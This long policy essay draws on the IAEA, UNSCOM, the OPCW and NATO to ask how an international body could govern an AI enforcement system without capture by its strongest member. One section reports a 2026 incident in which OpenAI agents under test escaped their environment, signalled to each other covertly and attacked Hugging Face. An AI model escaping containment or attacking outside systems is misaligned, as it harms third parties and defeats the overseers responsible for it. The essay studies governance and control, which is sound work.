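Article VI of the IAEA's Statute creates two kinds of Board seat. Each year the outgoing Board designates the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology, plus the most advanced member in any of eight world regions that has none of the ten. In practice this fills 13 seats, and the General Conference, the annual meeting of all members, elects the other 22 for two-year terms. Elected members must then stand down for a term, but the Board can designate the same countries every year.

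Each of the Board's 35 members has one vote, and none has a veto. The United States has less than 3% of the votes, compared with the 52% of the equity it would hold under the proposal in "Intelsat for AGI". The budget needs two-thirds of the votes cast, and most other decisions need a simple majority. Abstentions don't count as votes, but 24 members must be present.

Governments argued over Board seats before the IAEA existed. According to *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026), India warned in 1956 that a few industrial countries would dominate the Board and create "a colonial situation". In 1961 the Soviet Union complained that the Western powers and their allies had an "automatic voting majority". It wanted socialist, capitalist and neutral countries to each have a third of the seats, but never formally proposed this.

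Iran has more recently attacked the "self-perpetuating, quasi-permanent membership" of the technologically advanced states, which is a fair description of the Board's 13 designated seats. But the members holding those seats include rivals such as Russia, China and the United States, and even if all 13 agreed, they would need the votes of five elected members for a majority of the full Board.

The original distribution of seats has been hard to change. In 1999 the General Conference approved an amendment enlarging the Board to 43 seats, but it takes effect only once two-thirds of the agency's members accept it. IAEA's *What you need to know about the Amendment to Article VI* confirms that it is still not in force. Mayhew counts 68 acceptances by 2025, only eight of them since 2017, when the amendment needed 120. New countries joining the agency raised the number required by 24 between 2007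 and 2025. At these rates the amendment will never take effect. The founders of an AI regime should expect their first distribution of board seats to last a long time.

### How a case reaches the Security Council

Inspectors report a suspected violation to the Director General, who heads the agency's staff and passes the report to the Board. If the Board finds that the state has failed to comply, it calls on the state to remedy the violation. Under Article XII of the Statute, the Board must also report non-compliance to all members, the UN General Assembly and the Security Council.

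The Statute sets no deadline for that report, so a majority can find a violation and delay the referral while diplomats negotiate. The Board's own penalties are mild. It can cut off technical help, ask for the return of equipment and recommend that the General Conference suspend the state's membership rights. No state can veto the Board's finding of a violation, but only the Security Council can impose binding sanctions or authorise force, and each of the five nuclear-weapon states has a veto there.

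### Six votes on Iran

Iran's case has gone through this procedure twice.

| Date | For | Against | Abstained | What the Board did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 September 2005 | 22 | 1 | 12 | Found Iran in non-compliance, but set no date for a referral |
| 4 February 2006 | 27 | 3 | 5 | Reported Iran to the Security Council |
| 12 June 2025 | 19 | 3 | 11 | Found Iran in non-compliance again |
| 20 November 2025 | 19 | 3 | 12 | Demanded an account of Iran's uranium and regular reports on it |
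| 10 June 2026 | 21 | 3 | 10 | Repeated the demand for information and access |
| 9 September 2026 | 23 | 3 | 8 | Reported Iran to the Security Council |

All six resolutions would have passed even if every abstaining member had voted against them. The closest result would have been 19 to 15, in November 2025. Russia and China voted against all four of the recent resolutions, so two very powerful members can't stop the Board. But the United States supported all six, so they don't show whether the Board would act against American opposition.

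The 2005 vote gave Iran a little over four months to negotiate under threat of referral. Russia and China abstained from that vote but supported the referral in 2006. Their support mattered more than the size of the majority, because either could have vetoed action by the Security Council. In July 2006 the Council ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium, with only Qatar voting against. It imposed sanctions that December and added to them until 2010. Iran responded to the referral by ending the wider access it had voluntarily given inspectors, and it continued enriching uranium.

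A 2015 deal suspended the sanctions on Iran and was written so that a veto could not block their return. If one of the parties complained that Iran had broken the deal, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025. Russia and China could not block it, although Tehran Times' *IAEA board passes anti-Iran resolution despite objections* reports that both joined Iran in denying its legal validity. The same procedure could work for AI chips if their licences expired unless the members voted to renew them. Expiry would take effect without states' cooperation because the chips would stop working, whereas states that rejected the return of sanctions could still trade with Iran.

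The June 2025 finding concerned uranium traces at sites Iran had never declared, which the agency had been investigating for years. A year later, the Board also asked what had happened to Iran's declared uranium, demanding "complete information on nuclear material inventories" (Anews, *IAEA board passes resolution demanding information on Irans uranium stocks*, 2026). According to JNS's *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran nuclear reporting*, Western officials had discussed a referral at that stage but left it out of the resolution.

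The Board referred Iran to the Security Council in September 2026, fifteen months after finding it in non-compliance. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the Council is unlikely to act because Russia and China oppose action. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, called the referral "an exercise in futility" in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026). The Board followed the same rules as in 2006 and had almost as large a majority, but this time two states with Security Council vetoes sided with Iran.

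### War the day after a vote

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, a day after the Board's finding, and the United States joined on 22 June. Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), a Persian text of the agency's latest report on Iran, describes what followed. Inspectors stopped work when the attacks started, and by the end of June the agency had decided to withdraw them all for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. Rafael Grossi, the Director General, agreed new inspection procedures with Iran in September, but Iran cancelled them on 20 November, the day of the Board's next resolution.

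A second war began on 28 February 2026. Mint's *Iran Nuclear Impasse Deepens After US Wins UN Watchdog Vote* notes that it, like the first, began a day after the agency reported on Iran, this time on renewed activity near the bombed sites.

Iran's foreign minister has asked whether the agency was giving political cover for the attacks. The Board's finding can't have prompted the first attack overnight, since an air campaign of that size takes months to plan. The finding may have made the bombing easier to defend, but it did not authorise force. That June, Grossi also said his inspectors had no proof of a systematic Iranian effort to build a weapon, so the two agency members that attacked Iran had gone well beyond anything the agency had found.

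The bombing also left the agency knowing much less about Iran's uranium. Before the war it estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg enriched to 60%, enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* reports that the agency believes more than 200 kg remains at one site, but nobody has been able to check. JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn't disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026) reports that Grossi told the Board in November 2026 that Iran had still not accounted for its declared material. The United States, Britain, France and Germany again asked for access to the bombed sites, apparently without calling another vote.

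Iran has a reason to hide its uranium whether it wants to build a bomb or only to keep the uranium. The Board's resolution of November 2025 asked for reports on the uranium's location, quantity and chemical form, and on Iran's centrifuges. ABNA's *War of Statements at IAEA Meeting* reports Iran's claim that the United States sees the inspectors' information and could use it to choose targets. The article gives no evidence of a leak, but the United States wouldn't need a leak, because it receives the Director General's reports as a member of the Board.

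An AI regime would have the same difficulty. To detect forbidden training, it would need the location of every large group of chips. The treaty draft from *If Anyone Builds It* allows members to bomb AI hardware as a last resort, and every member would get the list of locations, including those with the best air forces.

### Money, intelligence and jobs

The United States pays about a quarter of the agency's regular budget, roughly nine times its share of the Board's votes, and also makes large voluntary contributions. In September 1982 the General Conference rejected the Israeli delegation's credentials. The United States walked out and suspended its payments, which the majority that had won the vote could not replace. It returned early the next year after the Director General confirmed that Israel was still a full member.

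Under the IAEA Statute, a state that owes at least two years' contributions loses its vote, unless the General Conference accepts that the failure to pay was beyond its control. According to La Nación's *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council*, one Board member could not vote on the referral of Iran in September 2026 because it was in arrears. The rule is effective against small debtors. If the United States stopped paying, it would lose its one vote of 35 on the Board only after two years, and the agency would lose a quarter of its income well before then.

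Members can also influence the agency by choosing which intelligence to share. They are expected to provide whatever information they judge helpful, so a government can pass on evidence that incriminates a rival and withhold evidence that doesn't. Much of the agency's investigation of Iran's past weapons work began with documents from the United States and other governments. Inspectors can test such material, as they did when they took samples at the undeclared Iranian sites and found uranium, but foreign intelligence services still strongly influenced where inspectors looked first. A member that supplied most of the tips to an enforcement AI could similarly steer what it investigated without altering the model.

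The Statute forbids the staff to take instructions from any government, and forbids governments to try to influence them. Members can get around this through appointments, because a Director General who privately agrees with one member can help it for years without receiving an instruction. The Board appoints the Director General with the General Conference's approval, and in 2009 it chose Yukiya Amano of Japan after several close ballots. According to a leaked American cable from that October, he assured US diplomats that he was "solidly in the U.S. court" on every key strategic decision, including senior appointments and Iran. The diplomats who wrote the cable may have exaggerated, and Amano may have been flattering them.

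### Spying through the UN inspectors in Iraq

The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) shows how far a strong member can exploit an inspection system. The Security Council created it in April 1991, after the Gulf War, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles. The IAEA dealt with Iraq's nuclear programme.

UNSCOM had no intelligence service and few employees of its own. Governments lent it experts and paid their salaries, and the United States flew a U-2 spy plane for it. Iraq hid documents and equipment and moved them when inspectors approached. From 1996, inspectors recorded the radio traffic of Iraqi security units to track these movements, but they needed help from American, British and Israeli intelligence to decode it. The units that hid weapons also protected Saddam Hussein, so the recordings were just as useful to a government that wanted to overthrow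 him.

In 1998 American agencies took over UNSCOM's eavesdropping in Iraq. Scott Ritter, the American inspector who had run much of the earlier work, said that UNSCOM saw little of what the agencies collected. In March 1999 the Washington Post described a separate operation that the inspectors had not known about. UNSCOM had installed cameras at Iraqi factories, with relay stations to send the pictures to Baghdad, and the Post reported that American technicians had hidden equipment in that system that intercepted Iraqi military communications. US officials said publicly that their help had served disarmament, and Richard Butler, UNSCOM's chairman, denied letting anyone use the commission for espionage.

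By then UNSCOM had left Iraq. Butler reported in December 1998 that Iraq was not cooperating, and within days the United States and Britain started a four-day bombing campaign. Many of their targets belonged to the security units that the inspectors had been studying, which fits the suspicion that UNSCOM's work helped to select the targets but doesn't prove it. Iraq never let the Commission return, and for almost four years no UN inspectors were there to check its missiles or its chemical and biological weapons.

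The UN paid the staff of UNMOVIC, the body that replaced UNSCOM, and its head, Hans Blix, insisted that governments could give him intelligence but would get none in return. An AI regime should adopt both rules. They would be harder to enforce there, because an enforcement AI might read power use, network traffic and training code from every large data centre. A host state that secretly copied this data would learn its rivals' commercial and military secrets, even while the AI did its official job as intended. Votes, keys and audits of the model would not reveal the copying.

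### The removal of José Bustani

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects chemical plants and oversees the destruction of chemical weapons. Its first Director-General was José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat. The member states reappointed him unanimously in 2000, a year early, for a term lasting until 2005.

Bustani was trying to persuade Iraq to join the chemical weapons treaty, which would have brought OPCW inspectors into the country. The US government wanted to remove Saddam Hussein. Early in 2002 it accused Bustani of mismanaging money and taking ill-considered initiatives, told him to resign and asked Brazil to replace him. He refused. In March an American motion of no confidence failed in the OPCW's Executive Council.

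The United States then called a special meeting of the member states. It paid 22% of the organisation's budget, and delegates understood that it might stop paying. On 22 April 2002 the member states dismissed Bustani by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. The motion needed two-thirds of the votes cast and won 87%, although the 48 states in favour made up about a third of the organisation's members. Abstaining was the easiest choice for a government that disliked the dismissal but didn't want a quarrel with Washington.

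Bustani believes that the United States removed him because inspections in Iraq would have weakened the case for war. American officials blamed his management. Both could have played a part, but member states had unanimously reappointed him after seeing his management for three years. He appealed to the tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes for many international bodies. In July 2003, after he had been replaced and the war had taken place, the tribunal ruled the dismissal unlawful and awarded him his remaining salary and €50,000 in damages.

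The United States had no special vote in the OPCW and did not need one to have the director-general removed. The members of an AI regime could make a similar removal harder by requiring proven misconduct, an independent hearing before the dismissal takes effect, and the support of a majority of all members. Under that majority rule, abstentions would count against the motion, and the 48 votes for removal at the OPCW would have fallen well short.

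### Why powerful states accept weak votes

The political scientist Randall Stone argues in *Controlling Institutions* (2011) that this pattern reflects a bargain. In his account, powerful states often accept fewer votes than their power would justify, and in return the other members tolerate informal practices that let the leading state take control temporarily when it cares intensely about a decision. Smaller states benefit most of the time, because the formal rules govern ordinary business.

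The leading state can override the organisation's rules because it has good alternatives outside the organisation, and the other members would lose a great deal if it left. But if it does this too often, other states stop trusting the organisation and take part less, which makes the organisation less useful to the leading state. On Stone's account, it should therefore override the rules only when it values a decision more than the cooperation it expects to lose.

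Much of his evidence comes from the International Monetary Fund, where the United States has about a sixth of the votes. He found that the Fund treated borrowers more leniently when they were important to Washington and badly needed a loan. Bustani's removal fits the theory well. So does UNSCOM, except that the other members can't have accepted a practice they didn't know about.

The theory is hard to refute if every American success counts as an override and every American failure is explained by saying the stakes were too low. Testing it requires a case in which the stakes were plainly high and the inspectors disagreed with the United States.

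### When the inspectors contradicted Washington

The IAEA's inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 under a Security Council mandate. The Bush administration argued that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme. It pointed to aluminium tubes, which it said were for uranium centrifuges, and to reports that Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger.

The inspectors visited the sites, interviewed Iraqi engineers and studied the purchasing records for the tubes. They concluded that Iraq had probably wanted the tubes for artillery rockets. The United States gave the agency copies of the Niger documents in February 2003, and the agency soon established that they were forgeries. On 7 March its Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that three months of inspections had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme.

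Vice President Dick Cheney said on television that ElBaradei was wrong. The United States and Britain could not get the Security Council to authorise an invasion, so they dropped their draft resolution. The inspectors left on 18 March, and the invasion began two days later. In 2004 the American-led team that searched Iraq after the war confirmed the inspectors' assessment that Iraq had not restarted its nuclear weapons programme.

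This result supports only part of Stone's theory. The stakes for the United States were very high, yet it did not get the agency to change its findings. Instead, it used the outside alternative he describes to bypass the agency. The findings survived partly because they rested on evidence the inspectors had gathered themselves. ElBaradei also presented them in public, so the United States couldn't suppress them or be the only source on what they contained.

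The United States then tried to deny ElBaradei a third term. The Washington Post reported in December 2004 that American officials had been listening to his telephone calls with Iranian diplomats, looking for material to use against him. No other government joined the campaign. The United States gave up, and the Board reappointed him in June 2005. Stone's idea of a cost may explain why this campaign failed when the one against Bustani had succeeded. After Iraq, other governments had much less reason to side with the United States against an inspector who had been proved right.

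The IAEA has been able to reach independent findings about other countries even when its strongest member wanted different ones, but it has had no power to stop that member from acting. An AI regime could reach independent findings fairly easily if its staff collected their own evidence and every member received the results at the same moment. Stopping the dominant member would require machines that kept working against its wishes. The United States could tolerate ElBaradei's report because it was free to ignore it. It would have far more reason to take control of an enforcement AI that could shut down an American data centre.

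## Can a joint command act in time without leaving the decision to its strongest member?

The IAEA's Board took fifteen months to refer Iran to the Security Council. An enforcement AI might have only hours to act before a large data centre passed the training limit in the draft treaty from *If Anyone Builds It*, and the members might not hear of the training run until after it had started.

Each additional member whose consent is required makes a timely decision less likely. Suppose a regime has nine members, and each independently has the same chance of agreeing to a justified order within six hours. The table shows the probability that enough of them would agree in time.

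| Consents required | If each member has a 90% chance | If each member has a 70% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 6 of 9 | 99% | 73% |
| 7 of 9 | 95% | 46% |
| 8 of 9 | 77% | 20% |
| 9 of 9 | 39% | 4% |

Real allies tend to hesitate together rather than decide independently. This would narrow the gap between the rows, but unanimity would still be the slowest rule.

If the board misses the deadline, the decision falls to the engineers on duty, who either act without an order or let the run continue. After a few such failures, the members would probably give the operators more discretion so that the system is useful. The dominant member gains most from this if it supplies most of the operators or hosts the machines. NATO has faced versions of the same problem several times, with the United States as the dominant member.

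### A nuclear fleet with many vetoes

In December 1960 the US Secretary of State, Christian Herter, suggested giving NATO five submarines armed with 80 Polaris nuclear missiles, according to Kustnetsov's *The Multilateral Force debates*. The idea grew into the Multilateral Force (MLF). The State Department's *Instructions for the Permanent Representative to the North Atlantic Council (Finletter)*, from June 1962, said the United States would accept a fleet with about 200 missiles that the participating allies jointly owned, paid for, controlled and crewed. Each ship would have at least three nationalities aboard, with none predominant. In January 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Rationale of the JUPITER Decision* presented the removal of the dual-key Jupiter missiles from Italy and Turkey as a step towards such a force.

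The Kennedy administration then replaced the submarines with surface ships. Time's *Multibafflement* reports that there would be 25 ships and that under the submarine plan each partner could have vetoed firing. The Press' *Details Of Nuclear Force Proposals* (1963) says there would be 26 or more, probably redesigned cargo ships. It adds that Britain and the United States could withdraw the bombers and submarines they were separately lending to NATO whenever they thought their supreme national interests required it. Joint ownership and mixed crews would have made it much harder for any member to take an MLF ship home.

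The United States never offered to give up its veto. In December 1964 the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 322* required that any charter make firing subject to American consent. The United States would reconsider the charter if Europe formed a political union able to make nuclear decisions, but any revision would need every member's approval, so the United States could still have blocked a change that removed its veto.

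The fleet might have been too slow to use in a war, but this would have done the United States little harm. According to the State Department's instructions, existing forces were adequate and there was no urgent military need for the new missiles. As with the British key for the Thor missiles, the United States could safely share control because it had other weapons. If it had its own enforcement system alongside a slow joint one, the other members would depend on the American system whenever time was short.

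France opposed the Multilateral Force (MLF) from the beginning, and Britain had strong reservations about its military value, according to the State Department's official history. Talks stalled after Britain elected a new government in October 1964, and the allies quietly dropped the plan in 1965. By 1966 President Johnson's advisers had agreed to concentrate on nuclear consultation, according to a note to the State Department's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 345*. That December NATO set up a Nuclear Planning Group, which gave the allies information and a chance to argue but no control over launch.

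The MLF was abandoned for political reasons before anyone could find out whether a force with so many vetoes would fire in time. Mixed crews did get a trial in 1964 and 1965, when sailors from several NATO countries served together on an American destroyer, the Claude V. Ricketts.

### Germany leaves the AWACS crews

NATO jointly owns a fleet of AWACS, radar aircraft that track and direct other planes. They have multinational crews and their main base is at Geilenkirchen in Germany. In March 2011 Germany abstained when the UN Security Council authorised military action in Libya. It then withdrew 60 to 70 soldiers from AWACS flights over the Mediterranean, according to SAnews' *Germany withdraws from NATO operations* (2011).

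Two days after that report, the German parliament voted 407 to 113 to send 300 soldiers to crew AWACS over Afghanistan (Stars and Stripes' *Germany to increase role in Afghanistan, stay out of Libya* (2011)). This freed other crews for Libya. NATO's experts had earlier said they could manage over Afghanistan without Germans, but the foreign minister told parliament that Libya had changed the situation, according to the German Federal Foreign Office (2011). NATO's Secretary General, Anders Fogh Rasmussen, later praised Germany's "flexibility" in an interview reported by The Local.

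The Libyan mission continued for seven months. NATO's *Last Air Mission of Unified Protector concluded* (2011) says AWACS directed all NATO aircraft over Libya. The NATO E-3A Component's *Component receives pennant for Operation Unified Protector* (2014) reports nearly 250 flights. Germany hosted the main base and had withdrawn its crews, but it did not stop the others from using the fleet.

This is encouraging, but Germany only wanted to stay out of the fighting, and a host that wanted to stop the mission could have done much more. In February 2003, before the invasion of Iraq, France, Germany and Belgium blocked NATO's plans to protect Turkey, which included sending AWACS. NATO moved the decision to a committee on which France did not sit, and Germany and Belgium then agreed. An enforcement regime could also escape deadlock by moving a decision to another committee, but the dominant member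 could then look for a committee in which it could win.

### Kosovo and the second set of orders

NATO's 78-day air campaign against Yugoslavia in 1999 is the best of these cases for judging speed, because 19 governments had to agree to start it. They gave some of their consent early. According to Cohen and Shelton (2000), the US Defense Secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, NATO's council approved orders for air strikes in October 1998. It soon suspended the orders but left them in place, so only one more decision was needed. In January 1999 the council authorized the Secretary General, Javier Solana, to order strikes. He did so on 23 March, the day the last peace mission failed, and the bombing began the next day.

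When NATO's air war for Kosovo began, the member governments had agreed on very few targets. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Airpower Made It Work* says there were about 50, because the alliance would support only limited action. *NATO's Air War for Kosovo* (Lambeth, 2001), a study for the research organisation RAND, says there were 51, enough for three nights. During the first week NATO called off up to half of its proposed missions, partly because of bad weather and partly because some allies refused to approve targets. It had no smooth procedure for reviewing targets until late April.

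NATO sped up by consulting fewer governments about each target. The third phase of the campaign extended the bombing to military targets throughout Yugoslavia. The council never formally approved this phase, but NATO proceeded from 30 March as if it had. From then on, only the United States, Britain and France reviewed individual aim points, and the other 16 members voted only on new categories of target. Military commanders came to approve many targets themselves, but politicians kept the final say over central Belgrade, Montenegro and places where a strike was likely to cause heavy civilian damage.

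Much of this discretion went to Americans. General Wesley Clark commanded both NATO and American forces in Europe. The United States provided about 70% of the aircraft and flew over 60% of the missions, according to *Kosovo Air Operations* (2001), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO. An American task force was responsible for all NATO targeting. The United States also had by far the most intelligence, so it proposed most of the targets.

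The United States kept some of its forces out of the joint system. NATO issued one air tasking order, the daily schedule that gives each aircraft its mission, and the American command in Europe issued another for cruise missiles and for B-2 and F-117 stealth aircraft. Lambeth reports that the Pentagon withheld the details of hundreds of these missions from its allies to prevent leaks and keep strict control. Targets on the American order got outside review only if they were politically sensitive or near civilians. American aircraft sometimes appeared without warning on the screens of NATO's AWACS radar planes. General Michael Short, who ran the air campaign, recalled that he constantly had to tell allied leaders to "trust me".

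Extra reviewers did not always catch mistakes either. On 7 May a B-2 bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which the planners had mistaken for a military supply office. Cohen and Shelton found that none of the databases used to check targets had the embassy's correct location.

The allies still had considerable influence. GAO attributes most of the campaign's departures from American military doctrine to the wish to keep the alliance together. Many American officers thought these compromises made the war longer and more dangerous, though nobody can know how a faster campaign would have gone or whether the alliance would have survived it. Cohen and Shelton also insist that the United States could not have fought alone, because it needed the allies' bases and airspace. Even small allies could therefore withhold something the campaign needed. Members of an enforcement regime would have much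 less to withhold if all the machines were on American soil.

### A week to recognise its own agents

In July 2026, AI agents whose hacking abilities OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report, Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* and Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. The date of the public announcement comes from The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

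| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May | Agents used an internal software store in unexpected ways to communicate with one another |
| Early July | Agents compromised the store and caused an outage |
| 9 July | The agents took the first action that investigators later recovered |
| 11 July | They entered Hugging Face's production systems |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cut off their access |
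| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | OpenAI identified the attack on its software store and began cancelling stolen credentials |
| 20 July | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the credentials and realised that its own agents were the likely attackers |
| 21 July | OpenAI announced this publicly |

Hugging Face had only its own records, but it ended the attack by OpenAI's agents two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*. By then the agents had taken 17,613 recorded actions, which a person checking one a minute without a break would need about twelve days to read. OpenAI had the agents, the machines and the logs, but didn't connect the attack with its own tests until seven days after it ended.

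A joint board would have less direct access to the logs than OpenAI's staff had. It would have to wait for the operator to notice a problem, understand it and report it before it could meet and vote. An enforcement regime should do better than OpenAI did, because its staff would be watching for this kind of event. But OpenAI went public the day after it made the connection, while a host state with something to hide might never report it.

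The members would therefore need their own live copies of the logs and their own people to read them. Hugging Face could act because it had evidence that did not come from OpenAI.

Oversight after the event also depended on the operator. On 24 July OpenAI said that outside advisers were helping with its review, which its own Safety and Security Committee was overseeing (Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026)). In August two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the warning signs in May and the week in which OpenAI failed to recognise its own agents. An enforcement regime should let the members who did not operate the system decide what a review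 covers.

### Authorising action in advance

The members could agree in advance on what the AI may do in an emergency. For example, if it detects an unlicensed training run heading for the legal limit, it could withhold the chips' licences for 72 hours without asking anyone. The board would have voted months earlier, so its slowness would matter less.

Even when the members authorise enforcement in advance, somebody still has to judge whether the facts fit the rule. A dominant member that ran the sensors could send false readings and have the AI shut down a rival's data centre under an order that every member had signed. Advance authorisation therefore makes it easier for one member to use the AI alone. To reduce this risk, the members could require matching evidence from monitoring teams in two rival blocs and limit each authorisation to a few shutdowns before it has to be renewed.

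NATO's experience in Kosovo suggests that the agreed list will also prove too short. Violators would study it and design projects that did not quite match any case. The members could respond with broader categories, as NATO did, but that would leave more decisions to the operators. This makes gradual capture easier, especially if only one country's experts can tell which category a run belongs in.

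### When the members disagree

For cases outside the list, the rules must specify whether a suspicious run continues while the members argue. If it does, self-exemption becomes easier, because the developer's government only has to prolong the argument. Stopping the run automatically makes unilateral use easier, since anyone able to raise an alarm can halt a competitor's work.

The choice between pausing a run and waiting depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Let *C* be the harm from pausing a lawful run, *H* the harm from letting a forbidden one continue, and *p* the chance that the run is forbidden. Pausing has an expected harm of (1 − *p*)*C*, and waiting has an expected harm of *pH*, so pausing is better when *p* is greater than *C*/(*C* + *H*). If the members think *H* is 99 times *C*, they should pause any run with more than a 1% chance of being forbidden. Right at that threshold,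 99 out of 100 pauses would be false alarms, so a pause ordered maliciously would be hard to tell from the rest.

The regime could limit how often each member can order a pause. If each of nine members could order four three-day pauses a year, two allies could stop a rival's data centre for 24 days, and all eight other members could stop it for 96. A separate limit on pauses for each data centre would reduce these totals, but a violator could wait until its rivals had used up the pauses allowed for its data centre.

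The rules must also specify how a pause ends. If it lasts until the board votes to lift it, a member with a veto can keep a rival's data centre shut indefinitely. If it lapses unless the board confirms it, the same member can end a pause on its own data centre by blocking confirmation. With 52% of the votes, as in "Intelsat for AGI", the United States could do whichever the rule allowed. The regime faces a similar choice when chip rules expire and some members want to extend them. For pauses, lapsing seems safer for the other members, because a dominant member that can exempt itself does less damage to them than one that can also keep their chips switched off, though the strongest developer would still be the hardest to stop.

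### Emergency powers that expire

A small duty team could have the power to act at once in cases that nobody foresaw, subject to review by the board within a few days. This is more flexible than a list, but it gives a few people real power for a short time. The host state could influence or replace them when it wanted to use the system alone, so emergency powers also make unilateral use easier.

Strict limits on what the team may do would help more than a short deadline. The team could be allowed to pause chips but not to sabotage or destroy them, since the board can reverse a pause. Even a pause can do lasting harm if a competitor moves ahead during it, so the team should need the board's approval before pausing the same facility a second time.

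The team should also be able to tighten the rules but never loosen them. The treaty draft lets its Director-General change limits for thirty days. If the team could lift the training limit for that long, a data centre with 100,000 H100s could perform about 128 times the computation allowed for one run, and a later vote to restore the limit would not remove the resulting model.

### Crews from several countries

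Mixed crews could speed up joint decisions, because engineers from every major member would see the same readings at the same time. Some could act as duty officers, with authority from their governments to approve routine orders on the spot. They could also object to an improper command before anyone carried it out.

Governments could still withdraw their engineers. If each shift needed engineers from a particular country, that country could stop the system by calling them home, and so protect its own laboratories. If the others could carry on without them, as the AWACS crews did over Libya, no single country could stop the AI this way, but the dominant member could also keep running it after the engineers who objected to an order had left.

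The MLF's rule of three nationalities, with none predominant, is a reasonable compromise if the three are not close allies, but it would be difficult to keep to. The country with the largest AI industry would have the most qualified engineers, and the other members might fill their places with people who could watch the screens but not run the system. Mixed crews would then make gradual capture easier, because the control room would look international while one country's engineers made the technical decisions. To prevent this, the other members would have to train enough engineers to run the whole system themselves, and regularly put them in charge for full shifts.

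## What could the other members do if the host state seized the system?

American planners faced a similar problem in 1946, when they were designing international control of nuclear plants. They doubted that any international guard could stop a state from seizing a plant on its own soil, so in their plan, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, they tried to ensure that the state would gain little by doing so.

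### Spreading the plants among nations

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposes an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations that would mine all uranium and thorium, run every plant that could make material for bombs, and do all research on nuclear explosives. States and companies could do safer work under licence, such as running small research reactors.

Under the plan in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the charter would require the Authority to spread its plants and stockpiles among nations to maintain a "strategic balance". A UN guard "could be little more than a token" against the host's army, so the real protection would be similar plants in other countries. If one state seized the plants on its territory, the others could take over those on theirs. Seizure would also give them an unmistakable warning, and the planners thought that state would then need a year or more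 to make enough weapons to affect a war, provided that the Authority kept stockpiles small and, where practicable, in a form unsuitable for bombs.

This balance would take years to create, because at first all the plants would be in the United States. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* reassured Americans that if the plan collapsed before it was complete, their country would still be in a favourable position. Soviet readers would have found the same passage alarming. The planners thought the timetable would affect whether states accepted the plan but not whether it could work. That view seems wrong where seizure is concerned, since the other states would have no protection against it until they had plants of their own. An AI regime that began with American data centres would leave its other members unprotected in the same way.

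### The Baruch Plan and the Soviet objection

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal to the United Nations in June 1946. Baruch kept the international authority but added penalties for specific violations, such as making an atomic weapon. Under his plan, no permanent member of the Security Council could veto these penalties.

The Soviet Union wanted to ban nuclear weapons first, destroy existing bombs within three months, and set up supervision afterwards. It also refused to give up its veto. *Russia Wants Atomic Bombs All Destroyed*, a newspaper report from March 1947, quotes the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, as warning that the majority in the control body might make one-sided decisions. He said his country could not count on that majority's goodwill and would not let the body interfere in a state's economic life.

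He was right about the majority. In November 1948 the UN General Assembly approved the plan by 40 votes to 6, over Soviet opposition. The Soviet Union never accepted the plan, and in September 1949 Truman announced that the Soviets had exploded an atomic device.

The Baruch Plan's penalties would have depended on votes the Soviet Union expected to lose, whereas plants on Soviet soil would have given it some protection even if it lost every vote. China would be in a similar position in an AI regime with an American voting majority. Machines on Chinese territory might reassure China more than additional votes would, but the other members would then have to worry about a second powerful host.

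### Half the machines in one country

Forethought's plan for "Intelsat for AGI" would put half of the project's computing power in the United States and the rest in other founding countries. This would make the project more attractive to Washington. Electricity is also cheaper in the United States than in most of the other likely founding countries, and its supply would be easier to expand.

Under an even split, the United States would have half of the total and up to eight other countries would share the rest. If eight countries shared it equally, each would have 6.25% of the total, an eighth of the American share. None would have anything like the "similar facilities" that the 1946 plan relied on. They would have to combine their machines after a seizure, and they might disagree about who should run them.

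For an enforcement AI, the members should care more about whether the system could run without the host than about splitting it into equal halves. Such a system would probably need far fewer chips than a project to build AGI, so the members could put a complete installation in each of three countries. The regime could then continue if it lost one of them.

The other members could have much less warning than they would with nuclear weapons, because the host could start using a data centre with a decrypted model the same day it seized it. A state that seized a nuclear plant would have had to make material and then build bombs, and even Ukraine might have needed a year or more before it could use the finished weapons it inherited. To reduce what the host gained, the members could follow the 1946 principle of keeping dangerous material out of the plants. For an enforcement AI, that would mean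 giving it the ability to recognise disguised training runs but no skill at hacking or designing new models.

### A model can be seized without a seizure

A site that runs an AI model in the ordinary way has all the model's weights in memory, so a host state with 5% of the machines could take the whole model. Its agents could copy the weights while the international staff carried on as usual, and the other members would get no warning. Two assumptions of the 1946 plan therefore fail for an AI model: that a state could seize only the material on its own territory, and that everyone would notice.

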